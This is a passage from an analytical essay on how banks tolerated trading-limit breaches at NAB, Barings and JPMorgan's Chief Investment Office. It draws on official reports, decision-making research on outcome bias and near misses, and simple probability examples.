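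The four traders also received bonuses totalling A$790,000 for the 2003 financial year, according to *NAB to reopen options desk*, another Risk.net article. Skeers reports that Duffy received A$265,000 and Bullen A$215,000, which more than doubled Bullen's salary. Dillon, who was approving the breaches, received A$500,000. The bonuses make it hard to believe that breaches counted for much against anyone, though they do not prove that the bank was rewarding breaches.

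### What the traders hid

The figures in the breach reports left out losses that the traders were concealing. Rajwade writes that the concealment began in 2000–01, partly to smooth the desk's reported monthly profits. The books overstated the value of the options portfolio by A$4 million at the end of that year and by A$8 million a year later. Later profits had made up the difference by October 2002, but the gap had reopened to A$5.5 million by the end of August 2003. It was A$42 million a month later and eventually reached A$360 million.

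In one method, a trader entered a currency deal at an absurd rate, in one case US$0.0075 per Australian dollar, shortly before the system calculated the day's profit. He corrected the rate after the calculation and before the back office began checking. The traders also booked one-sided internal deals, so that a gain appeared with no matching loss elsewhere in the bank. This became easier in October 2003, when junior back-office staff took an email from a trader to mean that they no longer had to check internal deals, and stopped checking them without telling their managers.

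The bank was supposed to value the portfolio with rates from independent brokers. At the traders' trial, witnesses testified that the desk typed the rates it wanted into a spreadsheet and emailed the spreadsheet to brokers, who returned it as though the figures were their own. The brokerage firms denied wrongdoing. Bullen told the court that the bank's risk staff could have exposed the false rates with "one call to another bank", according to a column in the NZ Herald.

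### The witnesses and the investigators

Bullen told the *Australian Financial Review* that NAB tolerated the breaches because the desk was making A$25 million to A$45 million a year. He said the bank's attitude was that "it doesn't really matter how that money came about". Bullen, whom a jury later convicted, had every reason to share the blame, but APRA's investigators heard something similar from people with less at stake. They wrote that they frequently heard the expression "Profit is king" when they interviewed staff in the corporate and institutional bank (BBC News, *Australian watchdog condemns NAB*, 2004). Dellaportas, Cooper and Braica also concluded in *Leadership, Culture and Employee Deceit* (2007), an academic study of the official reports, that the bank's leaders had helped create a profit-driven culture that affected its currency trading.

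Dennis Gentilin joined the Melbourne dealing room as a junior trader in 2001. He told the journalist Christopher Niesche that unethical behaviour had become normal there and that a junior employee could hardly object. He tried to ignore it, and at times he wondered whether the problem was his own. After he moved to London, a colleague told him during an argument how large the hidden losses were. His wife and another colleague urged him to act, and he reported the losses to his boss's boss.

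Gentilin's account is the closest thing to direct evidence that people on the desk got used to misconduct. But by the time of the interview he had taken a psychology degree and written a book on ethical failures, so when he says misconduct was "normalised" he may be fitting his memories to a theory he learned afterwards. His admission that he looked away for a long time is more persuasive because it reflects badly on him.

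Catherine Walter, a NAB director and a lawyer, argued that nobody could honestly present PwC's report as independent (Walter, 2004). She made the argument in a letter to the board dated 3 March 2004, nine days before the bank released PwC's findings. PwC had earned more than A$17 million from NAB the year before. It supplied about 1,000 days of work a year to NAB's internal audit department, and a team that included a PwC manager had audited the foreign exchange operation in January 2003. The lead investigator was also the partner in charge of PwC's relationship with the bank.

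She also objected that PwC was reporting to the board's risk committee, which had been responsible for risk since 29 August 2003. More than 90% of the losses came after that date. The committee met once before the losses were discovered, on 21 November, and its papers for that meeting included a presentation on VaR limits and excesses. On the same day, the market risk unit sent the head of the Markets Division a memo describing significant levels of breaches. According to Walter, committee members then commented on drafts of a report that should have assessed their own conduct.

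Walter also had a personal interest, because she had chaired the audit committee, whose oversight was in question too, and a report that was harder on the risk committee might have been easier on her. The other non-executive directors moved to have shareholders remove her, and she announced her resignation on 6 May, according to Bright Law's *NAB 2004 foreign currency case study*. But the facts she gave about PwC's fees and previous work are specific, and by her account the bank's own probity advisers agreed that PwC had an actual conflict of interest.

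Her challenge most weakens PwC's conclusions about directors and internal audit. It casts much less doubt on the finding that Dillon kept approving breaches, because PwC had little to gain by inventing that. APRA, which did not depend on NAB for fees, also criticized complacent and unquestioning line managers, according to Risk.net's *NAB releases Apra report*. APRA had its own reputation to protect after failing to press its warning in 2003, but that gave it a motive to stress how much it had told the bank, and the January letter shows that it had told the bank.

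### NAB against Vaughan's account

NAB had a standard and departed from it. The desk's limit was A$3.25 million, the bank's own systems reported the excesses, and Dillon acknowledged each one by approving it. But the bank lacked a clear rule about what should happen next. *NAB releases Apra report* says APRA found that there was no formal policy for dealing with breaches, and that there was confusion over who could order a desk to cut its risk. A waiver at NASA was a defined step in a written process, whereas an approval at NAB could mean almost anything, which made it easier to approve a breach and do nothing more.

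For the supervisors, the comparison is weakest in how they reviewed evidence. Thiokol's engineers cut up rubber rings and tested them under pressure before calling the damage acceptable. NAB's managers attributed breaches to the unreliable VaR system without investigating whether it accounted for any particular one. Both explanations made warnings seem familiar, but the engineers, though wrong, had tested theirs.

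In Vaughan's account, deviance becomes normal gradually, as each acceptance makes the next one easier. The treatment of the new VaR figures in October 2003 looks like this, because managers applied an old excuse to new evidence without asking whether it still held. The total of 800 breaches does not establish a gradual change, because if Dillon had approved them all without question from the first day, the bank would have had a lax supervisor and no standard would have eroded. Better evidence would be that he questioned the early breaches and then stopped, or that he approved steadily larger ones.

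Production pressure was plainly present, but it differed from the pressure on the shuttle engineers, who had no bonus that depended on the next launch. Dillon received half a million dollars in a year when he was approving the excesses of a desk he supervised, so it is harder to rule out that he knew the approvals were improper and thought they were worthwhile. His openness is somewhat at odds with this, because he gave his approvals on a record that other managers received, and people don't usually do that with something they expect to be punished for.

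There was structural secrecy at NAB as well. There were warnings about the desk in the risk department, in the chairman's correspondence and in reports to the Markets Division, but no one saw them together and acted on them. APRA described a "regimented" culture that discouraged staff from taking problems to the board. But whoever warned off the auditors by calling the traders untouchable was deliberately stopping an inquiry, which is not structural secrecy. That person presumably thought an inquiry might disturb something.

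Normalization of deviance fits the false trades least well. Vaughan's engineers defended their reasoning in formal reviews. The traders changed false exchange rates after the profit calculation and before the back-office check, which makes sense only if they knew that the back office would object. In a passage reproduced on the website *Prudent Banking*, APRA blamed the losses "first and foremost" on the traders' collusion, and only then on lax line management and weak controls. It added that the controls had failed more through poor implementation than poor design. Normalization of deviance can help explain why nobody acted on the breach reports, but not why the traders falsified the books.

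### Can people normalize a rule they know they are breaking?

One might object that even this stretches the term. On a natural reading, people have normalized a deviation when they no longer see it as one. But according to Lawyers Weekly, Lewis told his audience that NAB's traders knew they were breaking the bank's rules and regarded those rules as "just bureaucracy that got in the way" of what the bank really expected. If that counts as normalization, so does most workplace misconduct, since people who break rules can usually say why the rule is silly. The term would then add nothing to the statement that they knowingly broke the rules.

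Vaughan found that the shuttle engineers at NASA knew the rings were not behaving as designed and wrote it down after every damaged flight, but had come to see the departure as acceptable. Contrary to the objection, then, people can normalize breaching a rule they know about. The better test is whether they would openly defend the practice to those with the authority to stop it. Dillon's approvals at least partly pass this test, but the false trades fail it.

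Vaughan's concept is most defensible on a trading desk when it is applied to the supervisor. A trader may knowingly exceed a limit to earn a bonus, which is ordinary rule-breaking, while the supervisor who signs the approval has come to see such breaches as routine paperwork and so has normalized them. The concept applies only to what the supervisor can see, and the figures that Dillon approved left out the hidden losses.

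Gentilin's story also raises the possibility that the traders had normalized the concealment among themselves, though they still knew the bank's standard well enough to hide the practice from everyone else there. Gentilin said that misconduct was simply how things were done there, and Lewis found that the four traders didn't think they had done anything wrong. Gentilin knew the bank's standard too. Once he learned the size of the losses and talked to people outside his team, he asked himself, "What the hell am I thinking?" and reported them.

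## Why profit is weak evidence that a breach was safe

A profitable breach is weak evidence that the trader is skilled or that the limit is too tight. The reported profit may not exist. If it does, it may come from luck, or from a strategy that has not yet had its big loss. Even a skilled trader can lose more than the bank can afford. A manager who is neither greedy nor lazy may still excuse the breach because he thinks the profit shows that the trader is good, and that the limit must therefore be too tight for him. At NAB, where investigators kept hearing that "Profit is king", few people would have found this reasoning odd.

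### What one profitable day shows

A skilled trader might have an average yearly gain equal to one standard deviation of his yearly results. Over about 252 trading days a year, that works out to an average daily gain of only 0.06 daily standard deviations. If his results follow the bell curve, he makes money on about 52.5% of days, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill. If a manager thinks a trader is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, learning only that a breach ended the day in profit raises the chance that he is skilled from 50% to about 51%.

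A longer record helps, but slowly. This trader's expected total gain will take about four years to reach two standard deviations, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck.

Skill doesn't determine how large the limit should be either. Even this trader loses money in about one year in six. If he holds five times his limit, his average gain is five times as large, but so is his loss in a bad year. His profits don't show whether the bank could survive that loss, which depends on its capital and how quickly it could sell.

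### A losing strategy with a good record

That example assumed gains and losses of similar size. Some strategies make small gains almost all the time and very occasionally take a huge loss. Suppose a strategy gains $2 million in 98% of months and loses $150 million in the other 2%. On average it loses $1.04 million a month (0.98 × $2 million − 0.02 × $150 million). But if the months are independent, a bank that runs this strategy for a year has about a 78% chance (0.98^12) of making a profit every month.

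Now suppose the manager thinks the trader is equally likely to be using this dangerous strategy or a safe one that gains $2 million every month. The safe strategy always produces a clean year and the dangerous one does so 78% of the time, so after a clean year the chance that the trader is using the dangerous one is 0.78 / (0.78 + 1), or about 44%. More clean months reduce this chance gradually.

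| Straight monthly gains | Chance that the dangerous strategy produces them | Chance that the trader is using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 12 | 78% | 44% |
| 36 | 48% | 33% |
| 60 | 30% | 23% |
| 120 | 9% | 8% |

The chance of at least one $150 million loss over the next twelve months was 10.8% before the clean year and is 9.5% after it. The trader's expected profit is positive because he may be using the safe strategy, so a manager who cared only about averages would let him continue. But banks set limits to guard against losses as large as $150 million.

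The comparison also favors the trader, because few honest desks make money every month. Suppose the safe trader has a modest loss in one month out of five. He would then make money in all twelve months of a year only about 7% of the time, and a year without a losing month would raise the chance that a trader is using the dangerous strategy from 50% to about 92%. When a desk's business should produce some losing months, an unbroken run of gains is a reason to worry.

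Selling options can work much like the dangerous strategy. The seller collects a fee up front and keeps it if prices stay calm, but owes the buyer money if prices move far. Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses broke the British bank Barings in 1995, sold many options that would make him money if Japan's Nikkei 225 share index stayed roughly where it was. According to Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling*, his options were worth about $178 million at the end of December 1994. An earthquake struck Kobe in January, the market fell, and by the end of February the options showed a loss of about $108 million.

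### Doubling up after losses

A trader can also produce a good record by raising the stake after every loss. Suppose he bets $1 million on a coin toss, doubles the bet each time he loses, and stops as soon as he wins. If he loses three times he is down $7 million, but a win on the next bet brings in $8 million and puts him $1 million ahead. If he has enough money for six bets, he finishes each round $1 million ahead unless he loses all six bets, which happens once in 64 rounds on average and costs him $63 million. His average result is zero, but he has about an 83% chance of making a profit in twelve rounds in a row.

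Now suppose the bank caps each bet at $4 million. In one round in eight, he loses three times and has to stop, down $7 million. His average result is still zero, but his chance of twelve profitable rounds in a row drops to about 20%. Ignoring the cap raises that chance back to 83%, even though he is no better at guessing coin tosses. A manager who then cites the trader's clean record as proof that the cap was unnecessary is wrong, because much of that record comes from breaking the cap.

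Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Leeson traded like this. He was betting that Japanese shares would rise and government bonds would fall, mostly through futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. They looked first at all trading in Nikkei futures on the Singapore exchange, SIMEX. From November 1994 until Barings collapsed, volume tended to rise the day after these bets combined lost money. A 1% loss was associated with about 4,400 extra contracts the next day. They found no reliable increase after winning days, and no reliable link in the four months before November.

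This is suggestive at best, because the figures include everyone who traded on SIMEX and past losses explained only about 9% of the variation in volume. Leeson's positions in his last month are better evidence. They grew as his losses mounted, and he made modest sales only when he was ahead. He wasn't strictly doubling after each loss, but trading this way has the same effect on a trader's record while his luck holds.

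The evidence for the earlier years comes largely from Leeson's memoir, which Brown and Steenbeek quote. In 1993 he was "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off", and in July a rising market turned a £6 million loss into a profit. He was overjoyed and thought he would never go through such tension again, but he had to return to his secret account first thing on Monday morning.

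### A profit too large for the limit

Managers can also ask whether a trader could have earned the reported profit within the limit. Suppose a desk may hold up to $50 million of shares whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. At the full limit, the desk's daily result has a standard deviation of $500,000. If daily results are independent, the standard deviation over a quarter of 63 trading days is about $4 million (√63 × $500,000). A reported quarterly profit of $50 million would be more than twelve standard deviations above zero.

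Skill alone cannot explain a $50 million profit within the limit. If price changes follow a bell curve, the average daily move, up or down, is about 0.8%. A trader who held the full limit and guessed the direction correctly every day would make about $25 million in the quarter. The desk would have to hold about $630 million for a $50 million profit to be an ordinary good result, one standard deviation above zero.

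The calculation assumes that the desk takes one position a day, that the $50 million limit covers its whole exposure, and that price moves are its only source of income. In a volatile market with 3% daily moves, the standard deviation of quarterly profit would be about $12 million, and the profit would still be four standard deviations above zero. A desk that opens and closes positions many times a day gets more chances to profit from the same limit. So does a desk that profits from small price gaps, as the UBS desk could.

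Client business could change the answer. A desk that earns 0.1% on each client trade can make $50 million without taking much risk, but it would need to trade $50 billion in the quarter, or roughly $800 million a day. Clients have their own records of those trades, so someone outside the desk can check them. The $50 million is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. UBS's managers had such a reason in 2011, when the ETF desk's revenue grew much faster than its limits, but they didn't act on it.

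### The profits Barings praised

Barings had both problems. Its most admired profits were too large for the business that supposedly earned them, and they were also false. Leeson was meant to do arbitrage, which means profiting from price gaps between nearly identical assets. Nikkei futures traded on both the Osaka exchange and SIMEX in Singapore. When the prices differed, he was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades once the gap closed. An Osaka contract was twice the size of a Singapore one, so he should have sold two contracts in Singapore for each one he bought in Osaka. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, explains that he was buying in Singapore as well. If the Nikkei fell, he lost money on both exchanges.

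Nick Leeson hid the Singapore positions in account 88888, which he opened on 3 July 1992, two days after Barings began trading on SIMEX. The bank's system listed it as an account for correcting small errors. Within days he had the software changed so that reports of market activity excluded it. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he would move unhedged positions from the official accounts into 88888 about thirty seconds before the market closed. He later adjusted the prices of these transfers to favour the official accounts. An adjustment that added £1 million to the profit London saw would add the same amount to the hidden loss in 88888, so Barings as a whole gained nothing.

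In 1993 Barings' Singapore futures company reported a net profit of S$20 million (about $14 million), ten times the previous year's. Shale, writing in Euromoney, reports that this protected Leeson from outside interference, and quotes a colleague who called him "the blue-eyed boy who could do no wrong". He actually lost £21 million that year, according to The Independent. In 1994 he lost £185 million, while the group that included his trading reported five times its planned profit. Barings' managers at one point credited his arbitrage with more than 60% of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after bonuses, but would have shown a loss of about £83 million if they had included Leeson's losses.

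Leeson's managers were delighted. Michael Killian, one of his bosses, called him a "turbo arbitrageur" in February 1995, the month the bank failed. The chairman, Peter Baring, had concluded that making money from securities was "not actually terribly difficult".

They had an explanation for the profits. Barings belonged to both exchanges, so when a client ordered futures in Osaka, it could buy them more cheaply in Singapore, charge roughly the Osaka price and keep the difference. Client business of this kind can produce large profits within small limits. The Reserve Bank of Australia adds that genuine arbitrage needed enormous trading volumes, which helps explain why large trades and large cash requests from Singapore didn't alarm managers in London.

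But nobody checked the explanation. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) was the official British account. Summarizing it for Parliament, Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said managers in London generally believed they were lending the money to clients (Hansard, 1995). On that view, they had lent clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral, and the bank's credit committee had never formally reviewed the loans. If managers had examined the information behind Singapore's requests for cash, they should have found that it was meaningless. The Board also thought managers should have treated the profits as "abnormal and questionable" long before the collapse. Inspectors in Singapore went further and found it "implausible" that managers believed such good returns came with so little risk, according to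 The Independent.

Barings had a good chance to find out when its own auditors visited the Singapore office between 19 July and 1 August 1994. They warned senior managers in London that Leeson ran both trading and settlement, so he was keeping the records by which Barings judged him, and they recommended splitting the jobs. According to *Collapse of Barings*, a history from Singapore's National Library Board, the bank left him in both roles because of his experience and the profits he had made. By then he had hidden losses of roughly £114 million, based on The Independent's figures. A separate settlement team would have had to explain account 88888, and could well have exposed it.

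The manager's inference was especially damaging at Barings, which used Leeson's profits as a reason not to fix the weakness that let him invent them. On the British account, managers in London knowingly left a control missing, but they did not know about his positions and so were not tolerating breaches of his trading limits. People at the bank also stood to gain from the reported profits. Barings based the bonuses it paid in 1994 on overstated profits for 1993, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings PLC (in liquidation) & Anor v Coopers & Lybrand*, a summary of later litigation.

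Barings managers in London became worried about the size of Leeson's trading and in October 1994 sent a manager to Singapore to talk to him about it, The Independent reported, but the trading continued. In January 1995 an auditor found a discrepancy in the accounts, and Leeson invented a story to explain it. Singapore's inspectors estimated that if the bank had stopped him by the end of that month, it would have lost about a quarter of what it eventually lost and could probably have survived. Leeson lost £619 million in the first two months of 1995, and Barings went into administration on 26 February.

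### Why good results are so persuasive

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it by telling people everything the decision-maker had known, including the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man in pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

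Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven answered no, and their ratings still showed the bias.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to trading, forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, with a fair roulette wheel deciding every result. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. His choice scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The raters knew the odds and knew that the wheel was fair, so they could not learn anything about his judgement from whether he won. They also thought better of a decision to play safe when they learned that the refused gamble would have lost.

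These experiments were small, but the main result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The difference was larger than in the original, perhaps because they had no earlier answer to remember and repeat.

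Unlike the students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count, so many of them were following a principle they believed in. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

Neither experiment tested bank managers or anyone else with money or a career at stake. Aiyer and colleagues cite studies that come closer to those conditions. In one, the results of risky investments changed how much people trusted the financial agents who made them, even though chance alone had decided those results. In another, basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was so close that they could learn little from the result. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports a similar bias among trained pilots, so expertise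 does not seem to remove it.

The evidence is much weaker on whether a lucky result also makes people judge an act more *ethical*, which matters when the act breaks a rule. Francesca Gino co-wrote well-known experiments on this question. Harvard later found that she had committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce the key result of one of the experiments. Her findings should not count as evidence here until someone else produces better data.

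A profitable breach can also be a near miss, an event in which only chance prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but people who also read about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

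Leeson's recovery in July 1993 was a near miss of this kind. He seems to have drawn both lessons from it, since he felt relieved that the danger was over and proud of having held his nerve.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Their examples were hurricanes and oil drilling, not trading, but a bank could easily try the same thing by reporting a breach that made $6 million together with the amount it would have lost if prices had moved the other way.

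### When results do carry information

Banks hire traders to make money, and a manager who ignored profits could not tell a good trader from a bad one. Baron and Hershey argued that people can reasonably learn from an outcome when they don't know what the decision-maker knew, or when a series of similar decisions reveals the odds. A manager is often in both positions. Managers go wrong when they give a result more weight than it deserves, which is easy to do when the result is pleasant.

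Results deserve the most weight when a trader makes many independent bets of similar size. Suppose he makes 10,000 even-money bets and wins 52% of them. Luck alone would produce 5,000 wins, give or take about 50, so 5,200 wins are strong evidence of skill. A year of monthly profits contains only twelve results. If one rare loss could wipe out all the profits, even a long record may not include that loss.

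Losses can also be much more informative than gains. In the earlier example, twelve profitable months lowered the probability that the trader was using the dangerous strategy by six percentage points, but a single $150 million loss would prove that the trader was using it, because the safe strategy never loses. This is one argument for stop-loss limits, which make managers act on bad results without requiring them to relax after good ones.

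Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them. A trader can lie about his reasons, but the lie doesn't change what his trades earn. However, the outcome is a useful check only if somebody else measures it. Leeson controlled both his trades and the records of them, so he could falsify his results along with his reasons. A manager should therefore find out who calculated a profit before drawing any conclusion from it.

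Even an honest, well-measured record within a limit is poor evidence about positions far beyond it, because large positions are harder to exit. By the end, Leeson held 49% of the outstanding March 1995 Nikkei futures on SIMEX. Nobody could have sold that many without pushing the price down, and he had never had to sell so many before.

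## Raising the limit instead of enforcing it

When Gary Dillon approved breaches at NAB, he left the limit where it was, so the next excess still appeared as a breach in the bank's reports. A bank can also make a breach disappear by raising the limit above the position, or by changing how it measures the position so that the figure drops below the limit. Either change is accommodation if the bank leaves the position in place.

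Raising the limit is harder to object to than ignoring a breach, because the managers who change a limit usually have the authority to do so and leave a proper record. But it also removes the warning, so a manager who takes over the desk a month later will see a position within its limit and have no reason to ask about it.

### Accommodation and recalibration

Some limits should change. Suppose a desk with a $100 million limit shows a $140 million share position, but it has already agreed to sell $50 million of the shares to a client at a fixed price, and the risk system has missed the contract. The true exposure is $90 million. Correcting the system is justified recalibration, even though the breach prompted the check.

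Now suppose there is no such contract, and the desk's manager argues that $80 million of the shares are in unusually stable companies and should count at half their value. The reported position falls from $140 million to exactly $100 million. He may be right about the companies, but the rule would also suit someone who only wanted to get the position down to $100 million.

Four tests help separate the two cases. The first is who asked for the change. The desk gains from a looser limit, so its request needs an independent check, though the desk may also know the measure's faults better than anyone. The second is whether the change was under review before the breach. A review that began earlier cannot have been invented to excuse the breach, but the breach may still have hurried it or affected its result.

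A third test is whether the change was temporary. If the increase has an end date, someone has to decide again, unless the bank simply renews it or finds another way to remove the breach before then.

The last test is whether the desk cut the position in the meantime, or at least stopped adding to it. This is the most useful of the four because it doesn't require guessing at motives. A manager who sincerely doubts a measure doesn't know how much risk the desk is running, and so has a reason to keep the position from growing until somebody finds out.

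### JPMorgan's bet on bankruptcies

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Ina Drew ran the office from New York. A small team in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts in which one side pays a regular fee and the other covers the loss if certain companies fail to pay their debts. The bank called these trades the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and described them as protection against a wave of corporate defaults. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of the portfolio and draws on the bank's emails, recorded calls and internal reports.

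In late 2011 the team held a bet of about $1 billion that would pay off if enough American companies went bankrupt before the contracts expired in December. The parent company of American Airlines filed for bankruptcy on 29 November, and the bet made roughly $400 million, most of the portfolio's $453 million of revenue for the year. Drew received about $14 million in pay for 2011, and Bruno Iksil, the trader the press later called the London Whale, received nearly $7 million.

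That year the portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt its contracts covered, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. In December the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Selling positions would have done this, but the traders estimated that unwinding about a third of the portfolio would cost some $500 million. They instead bought positions that would gain if companies stayed healthy, hoping that these would offset the existing bets on default. By the end of March 2012 the net size was $157 billion.

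The new positions lost money from the start. The traders reported losses of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March.

### A higher limit and a new model

The first big breach involved value at risk (VaR). The bank had an overall VaR limit of $125 million and exceeded it for four days in a row from 16 January, mainly because of the credit portfolio. The CIO also exceeded its own limit of $95 million.

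Risk managers asked for a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, to expire on 31 January. John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, and Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, both approved it. The reason given to them was that the CIO would soon have a better VaR model. According to an internal notice that month, the model would cut the credit portfolio's VaR by an estimated 44%, to $57 million.

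The CIO began using the model on 27 January, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million because of the new model, not because anyone had sold positions. If VaR rises in proportion to position size, the CIO would have had to cut its holdings by 28% to get back under $95 million on the old model, but could increase them by 44% on the new one before reaching that level.

The case for a new model was reasonable. People in the CIO thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and they had been working on a replacement since 2011, well before the January 2012 breach. But the mathematician who built it worked in the CIO's own London office and had never built a VaR model before. The bank's final task force report, published in January 2013, found some evidence that the model-approval group had rushed its review under pressure from the CIO and may have been more willing to overlook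 problems as a result.

One of those problems was that someone had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets. Another was a mistake in a formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4% to 5%, the spreadsheet gave a change of about 11% (1 ÷ 9) instead of 22% (1 ÷ 4.5). This halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The mistake may not account for the whole drop in the CIO's figure, since the new model also differed from the old one in other ways. JPMorgan abandoned the model in May and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

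The first three of the four tests give mixed results, but the last shows that the change was accommodation. Risk managers outside the desk requested the higher limit, but the new model came from the business whose risk it measured. The model was under review before the breach, though the breach made it urgent. The higher limit was temporary on paper, but the new model arrived four days before it expired, so nobody had to deal with the old limit again. On the last test, the portfolio roughly tripled in size over the quarter. Whatever the model's merits, the managers let the desk use the room it created before anyone knew whether the lower figure was right.

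JPMorgan Chase's own first account, the July 2012 presentation *CIO Task Force Update*, is gentler. It acknowledged that the CIO's judgement and execution had been poor and that the office had not passed its problems up the bank properly. It described the limit breaches as "addressed within CIO" and the higher bank-wide limit as a temporary measure taken in anticipation of a lower VaR. The explanation of the higher limit is accurate, but it conflicts with the claim that the breaches were addressed within the CIO, because Dimon and Hogan, who did not work there, approved an increase that its portfolio had made necessary. The final report went somewhat further and said that Dimon should have done more to test what people told him.

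### Limits that the desk simply exceeded

The CIO breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times from 1 January to 30 April 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It had breached them six times in the second half of 2011. About 170 of the 2012 breaches occurred in the first quarter and 160 in April, or eight per trading day that month.

A position that is over three limits for ten days adds thirty breaches to the total, though managers may have had only one decision to make. On 23 March Drew ordered the traders to stop trading, so the breaches in April came largely from positions that the desk was no longer adding to and could not sell quickly. The earlier breaches are better evidence of how managers treated limits when they still had a choice.

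The longest-running breach involved credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with a safe borrower. The CIO had a limit on how much its portfolio's value could change if spreads moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded this limit by 100% in January, by 270% in early February, and by more than 1,000% in mid-April.

When risk staff raised the matter in February, Drew replied that she had no memory of the limit, called it "old and outdated" and said it needed to be redone along with the others. Her complaint had some merit, because the measure added up sensitivities to the debt of strong and weak companies as if their spreads moved together by the same amount. The spreads of weak companies usually move much further, so a portfolio that bet on one group and against the other could look safer or more dangerous than it was.

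But no new limit was ready. Drew had a fair argument for replacing the limit and treated it as a reason to carry on without one. Nobody raised the existing limit to fit the position, and the breach was simply tolerated for about three months.

The CIO's stop-loss thresholds were only advisories. Reaching one was supposed to alert managers to the losses, but nobody was required to sell, and the portfolio passed them repeatedly as its losses grew. The advisories also depended on the losses that the traders reported. In the first quarter the traders began valuing positions at more favorable prices within the market range instead of at the midpoint. By 16 March this had made the reported losses $432 million smaller than they would have been at the midpoint, according to a spreadsheet kept by a junior trader.

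The CIO lacked the most important limit, a cap on how much it could hold in a single credit index. JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded the same kinds of contract, had such caps for its desks. Most of the CIO's existing limits covered the whole office and none was specific to the credit portfolio, so the portfolio could grow from $51 billion to $157 billion without breaching any limit on its size. After the losses, the bank introduced more than 200 new or revised limits for the CIO, including limits on concentration.

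### Did past profit buy the tolerance?

The first evidence for this is that the breaches began just after the portfolio had made $400 million from a single well-timed bet on American Airlines. It had also made about $1 billion in 2009. The people who decided how to respond to the breaches had therefore seen the same traders make a profitable call a few weeks earlier. The traders' standing resembles Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit, the latitude to depart from norms that members earn by contributing to a group. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the CIO's managers also wanted more trades like the American Airlines one. When Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, the portfolio lost about $50 million, and the traders understood that they were expected to be on the winning side of the next default.

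However, nearly all of JPMorgan's breaches came while the portfolio was losing money. UBS's managers congratulated Adoboli on a breach that had just made $6 million, but JPMorgan's managers saw no such profit in February or March. A manager who tolerated breaches only because they were profitable would have stopped. Drew and the risk staff justified the breaches by saying that the measures were faulty and that better ones were coming, not by pointing to the 2011 gain.

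Pressure to avoid a loss fits these months better. Selling in January would have turned an uncertain future loss into a certain one of several hundred million dollars, more than the whole profit from American Airlines. Buying more postponed that loss. It also helped support the prices at which the traders valued their existing positions, because by then they were a large part of the market. In March alone they added around $40 billion of positions that would gain if companies stayed healthy. Leeson had done much the same in secret, but the bank's managers received reports that showed the CIO's positions growing.

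People in the CIO also genuinely distrusted the risk measures, but selectively. In early March another measure, which estimates the loss in an extremely bad year, put the credit portfolio's potential loss at $6.3 billion, about twice the January figure. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the CIO, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The final loss was $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, since the measure was not a forecast, but the doubling correctly indicated that the portfolio had become far more dangerous.

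Within about five weeks, the CIO adopted a new model that halved its reported risk and dismissed a measure that had doubled. NAB's managers had also dismissed the higher figures from their upgraded VaR system in 2003. General scepticism about models doesn't seem to explain these decisions, because it should have led managers at both banks to doubt some of the figures they liked as well.

The 2011 profit probably mattered most before any limits were breached. The portfolio grew more than tenfold that year, and managers neither limited its size nor gave it its own risk limits. They may well have paid it less attention because it was profitable and the bank regarded it as a hedge, though no document proves this. By 2012 the portfolio was so large that cutting it would be expensive, and the wish to avoid that expense can explain most of the tolerance of breaches, even if past profits had little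 influence by then.

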